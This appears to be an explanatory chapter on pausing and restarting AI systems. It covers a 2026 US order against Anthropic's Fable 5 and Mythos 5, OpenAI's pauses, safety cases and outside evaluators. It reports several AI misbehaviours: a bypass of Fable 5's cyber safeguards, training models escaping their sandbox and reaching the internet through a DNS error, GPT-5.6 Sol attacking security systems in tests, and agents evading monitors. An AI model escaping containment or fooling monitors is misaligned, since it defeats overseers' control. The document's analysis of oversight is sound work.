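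Proving that a fault is gone can take a lot of testing. Suppose an AI controller at a waterworks makes a dangerous error in 1 of every 1,000 runs. Engineers change the software and then run it 100 times without an error. Even if the change did nothing, the chance of 100 clean runs is 0.999^100, or about 90 percent. Bringing that chance down to 5 percent would take about 3,000 clean runs, or almost three weeks at ten minutes a run. Testing in a simulator could be much faster, but the simulator has to behave like the real plant. Finding the cause also helps, because engineers who know that the error occurs when a certain sensor sticks can test that situation directly.

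### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyber attacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted organisations for defending computer systems. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own staff. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

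The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so American customers lost both models too. Anthropic's other models stayed available. A government that wants to cut off only some users has to make sure beforehand that the company can identify them.

The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same flaws, and every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its weaker models, could write the same demonstration.

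If those tests are right, the withdrawal harmed customers a great deal but did little to hinder attackers, who could use another model. But the company that ran the tests wanted its product back, and the government has not published the directive or its evidence. Officials may also have worried about what else the bypass could unlock. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities.

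Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objects that the same standard would halt almost every new frontier model, because no developer can rule out narrow bypasses. This is a fair criticism of the trigger, which would have the same flaw as the AI Kill Switch Act's broad definition of loss of control.

### What changed before the models returned

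Access to the models returned in stages. On June 26 the government let a set of American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, 19 days after the order. Starting with a few known organisations was sensible, since Anthropic could watch them more closely than it could watch the general public.

Anthropic's main change was a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Opus 4.8, so a false alarm lowers the quality of the response but doesn't cut off service. False alarms became more common in routine coding and debugging.

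A 99 percent block rate is less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, an attacker would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Anthropic says the answers that get through are not detailed enough to help an attacker, and monitoring might catch someone who tried that often. The new classifier also targets only one technique, so its block rate is not evidence that other bypasses fail.

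Perez describes the models' return as a structured, evidence-based reopening, a step that current laws on stopping AI almost entirely neglect. The process was better than an arbitrary end date, but no published rule specified what would be enough for Anthropic to get the models back. Such a rule would have let the company prepare its evidence in advance and made it harder for officials to ask for something unrelated to the danger.

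Anthropic has started to draft a scale for rating bypasses with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The score depends on how much ability a bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort an attacker needs and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would presumably score low on the first measure. Governments could use the score to trigger a pause and to set a condition for restarting, such as requiring developers to block a high-scoring bypass in a fixed number of tests. But the companies drafting the scale also sell or host AI models, so someone else should set the limits.

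### OpenAI's summer pauses

OpenAI decided for itself when to pause and when to resume. Its first pause involved a model built for long tasks that had misbehaved during internal use in ways existing tests had not covered. OpenAI withdrew access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model's training and added monitoring before it let a limited group use the model again. Such tests are a good start for a restart condition because they check for the fault that caused the pause.

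The Hugging Face breach in July led to several overlapping pauses, and another incident led to a wider one in September:

| What OpenAI stopped | For how long | What it did before restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier models in its research clusters, for runs that could execute code or use tools with internet access | From just after the breach, with a separate decision for each kind of work | Checked each kind of work and moved some of it to more secure systems |
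| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Isolated its research systems better and monitored more of them |
| Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until August 28 | Introduced new safety and security requirements and tested its safeguards on smaller runs |
| Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | September 20 to October 1 | Had AI agents attack its defences and repaired the weaknesses they found |

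OpenAI announced the two-week pause on August 18. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and product work for customers continued. As secure systems became available, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work (research on making models behave as intended). This order makes sense because that work could produce the evidence needed to restart the rest. But the work also requires running the risky models, so it needs the same protection.

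OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted the large run on August 28, after putting new requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. The company had earlier said it wanted more evidence of aligned behaviour before going ahead. It did not publish a measurable standard that the run had to meet, so outsiders can't tell whether the evidence was sufficient or the company had simply waited long enough.

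OpenAI published one evaluation based on the July breach. The evaluation gave models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment and checked whether they attacked the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to attack those systems in 56 percent of tests, and the newer Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but a model that recognised the test might behave differently elsewhere.

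### The wider pause in September

Just over three weeks after the large run restarted, a model in training got limited access to the internet by exploiting an error in the settings of DNS, the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. OpenAI's work over the summer had evidently missed this error. But the monitoring had improved. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In July, OpenAI had not noticed for days that its agents were online.

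On October 1, OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company publicly described the restart on October 23 in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

Before restarting frontier AI training, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found unknown flaws in open-source software and errors in OpenAI's own settings, which let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody had released a new version with it.

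As far as the published accounts show, the September restart rested on a stronger test than the August one, because an attempt to break out can reveal weaknesses that a list of completed repairs would miss. But OpenAI claims only that its agents found no way to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. A harder route might still exist, and the attacking agents may share blind spots with the monitors. In a separate pilot review, METR and Redwood Research found several other weaknesses, one of which could have let agents avoid monitoring for hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its production safeguards, but neither group has verified the fixes.

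OpenAI also decided that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Removing the connection meant it did not have to prove that its models would never misuse it. An infrastructure operator can likewise restart an AI system with fewer permissions than before. A controller that could once choose any pump speed might be limited to a narrow range at first and regain the full range only after months of good results.

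### A safety case for restarting

Aviation and nuclear power often require a **safety case** before a system may run. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to use in a given context. The context matters because a model that is safe for drafting maintenance reports may be unsafe with access to pump controls.

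Suppose an AI controller at a waterworks raises the pressure dangerously because a sensor has stuck, and the operator switches it off. A safety case for restarting it might go as follows:

- **Claim:** The controller can no longer push the pressure above 8 bar.
- **Argument:** It now compares two different sensors. If it still makes a mistake, a separate device opens a relief valve at 7.5 bar.
- **Evidence:** The engineers have simulated 3,000 runs with a stuck sensor, tested the valve at full flow and practised switching to the simple controller.

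A reviewer can question each part of the waterworks' argument. For example, both sensors may depend on the same power supply, or the valve may be too small if two pumps run at once. Knight Capital's review mostly listed the controls the firm already had, so it contained no such argument to challenge. The waterworks also doesn't have to prove its AI is always right, because the relief valve limits the pressure even if the AI is wrong.

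Developers of frontier models have a harder task. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a goal and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power is difficult, because each new level of ability brings new and complex behaviour.

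Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, notes that American nuclear regulators require reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown is likely to happen less than once in 10,000 years, but nobody can calculate a comparable figure for a frontier model. She also warns that a hasty repair can teach a model to deceive. If developers train a model until it passes the test it failed, it may have learned to recognise the test, so the safety case should include situations the model did not encounter during the repair.

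### Who approves the restart

Hastings-Woodhouse designed her rules for a possible US government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Any worried member of the technical staff could stop a training run through a contact person, who would stay away from the model so that it could not manipulate them. That staff member might have to justify the stop in writing within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours.

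Longer pauses require approval from more senior people. This lets junior staff act quickly without giving one person the power to stop the project for weeks. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that someone might abuse even a short pause to sabotage the project, and mentions a weaker version in which staff could only request a pause. That would prevent some false trips, but harm could occur before the request is approved.

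Under one proposal, the technical team would have to present a safety case to the board before resuming training, including a plan for emergencies after the model goes into internal use. The proposal also includes checkpoints before training starts, between its main stages, before internal use and whenever a model gets new permissions. Passing a checkpoint would take more than a simple majority of the board.

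Such a scheme needs a rule for what happens if the board doesn't decide in time. If a pause ended whenever senior approval was late, a dangerous system could restart without anyone having approved it. A chemical plant's safety system keeps the process shut down until someone resets it. An AI controller should likewise stay off until a senior person decides whether to restart it, and that person should be required to decide by the deadline.

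A waterworks could use a simpler version. The shift operator could switch the AI off at any time, the plant manager would review the decision the same day, and the company's head of safety would have to approve the restart. The head of safety should not be responsible for the savings the AI brings. If the stop affected the water supply, the regulator should also see the safety case.

OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from one stage of development to the next, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company's Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. This gives senior people a role, but "may" leaves room for less senior staff to decide alone, and everyone involved belongs to OpenAI or its foundation.

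### Outside evaluators

Outsiders can check a safety case only if they can see the evidence behind it. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four organisations that study or test AI models. Depending on the assessment, these organisations can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and unreleased versions of models, and can talk to the staff responsible.

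Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models have tried to do so, and whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but may not ask it to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect its conclusions.

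These terms are much better than relying on the company's word. But the blogger thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they fall short of the September promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. Apollo, for example, can't publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something, so readers would at least know that information is missing.

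A short pause also limits what such evaluators can contribute to a restart. OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, too short for a four-month study. Evaluators who already knew the systems could check the repairs within days, so there is a strong reason to involve them before anything goes wrong. They would have even more influence if a company could not restart without their approval, though that would also make them responsible for the consequences of a long delay.

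### Calls to slow the whole frontier

The longest pause under discussion would apply to frontier model development in general. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped, more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies called for an international capacity to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as Perez recounts. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed embedded evaluators and coordinated checkpoints based on what models can do. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the proposal the same day.

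Under one such checkpoint, developers might agree to stop when a model could break into well-protected power grids without human help, and to continue only once their safeguards could reliably prevent such break-ins. This checkpoint would be slower than a circuit breaker, but it has the same parts, including a trigger and a restart condition.

The argument for pausing jointly is that a company that pauses alone may fall behind. If two developers are level and one stops for three months, the other gains a three-month lead and has little reason to stop too. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy at the time let the company lower its safeguards if a less cautious rival was overtaking it. A shared checkpoint would remove some of this pressure. She also thinks pauses will probably be necessary, because developers may be able to train very advanced models before anyone can make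 a sound safety case for them.

Muhammad Amir argues against a pause in *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs. He accepts that serious supporters want a limited, verified slowdown rather than a ban on all AI. But he argues that the United States would not stop if it could not check that China had stopped too, and that China would not stop while American companies were ahead. Inspectors can visit a uranium enrichment plant, whereas data, methods and skilled people are spread around the world. When the United States restricted exports of advanced chips, the Chinese manufacturer SMIC was within a year making chips that the controls should have blocked.

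Distrust is the strongest objection, but China's evasion of chip restrictions imposed by a rival doesn't show that it would break an agreement it had helped to write. Inspectors could probably find the large data centres that train the biggest models, though such checks would become less effective as training methods improved.

Amir would rather have governments agree on rules that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as requiring human approval for any use of lethal force and setting up direct lines for use in a crisis. Human approval fits that description less well than crisis lines do, because a military that waits for a person to approve each strike could lose to one that doesn't. An approval rule may therefore need some of the trust that he considers unavailable for a pause.

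A general slowdown would also be harder to end than one company's pause. Every participant would have to accept the evidence that safeguards had caught up, and the company closest to finishing its next model would have the most reason to call the safeguards adequate. Without an agreed restart condition, the slowdown could end as soon as one company lost patience, or continue after the danger had passed.

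Perez points out that slowing development would not stop models already in use. A waterworks could still use the extra time to test its fallback before more capable agents arrive.
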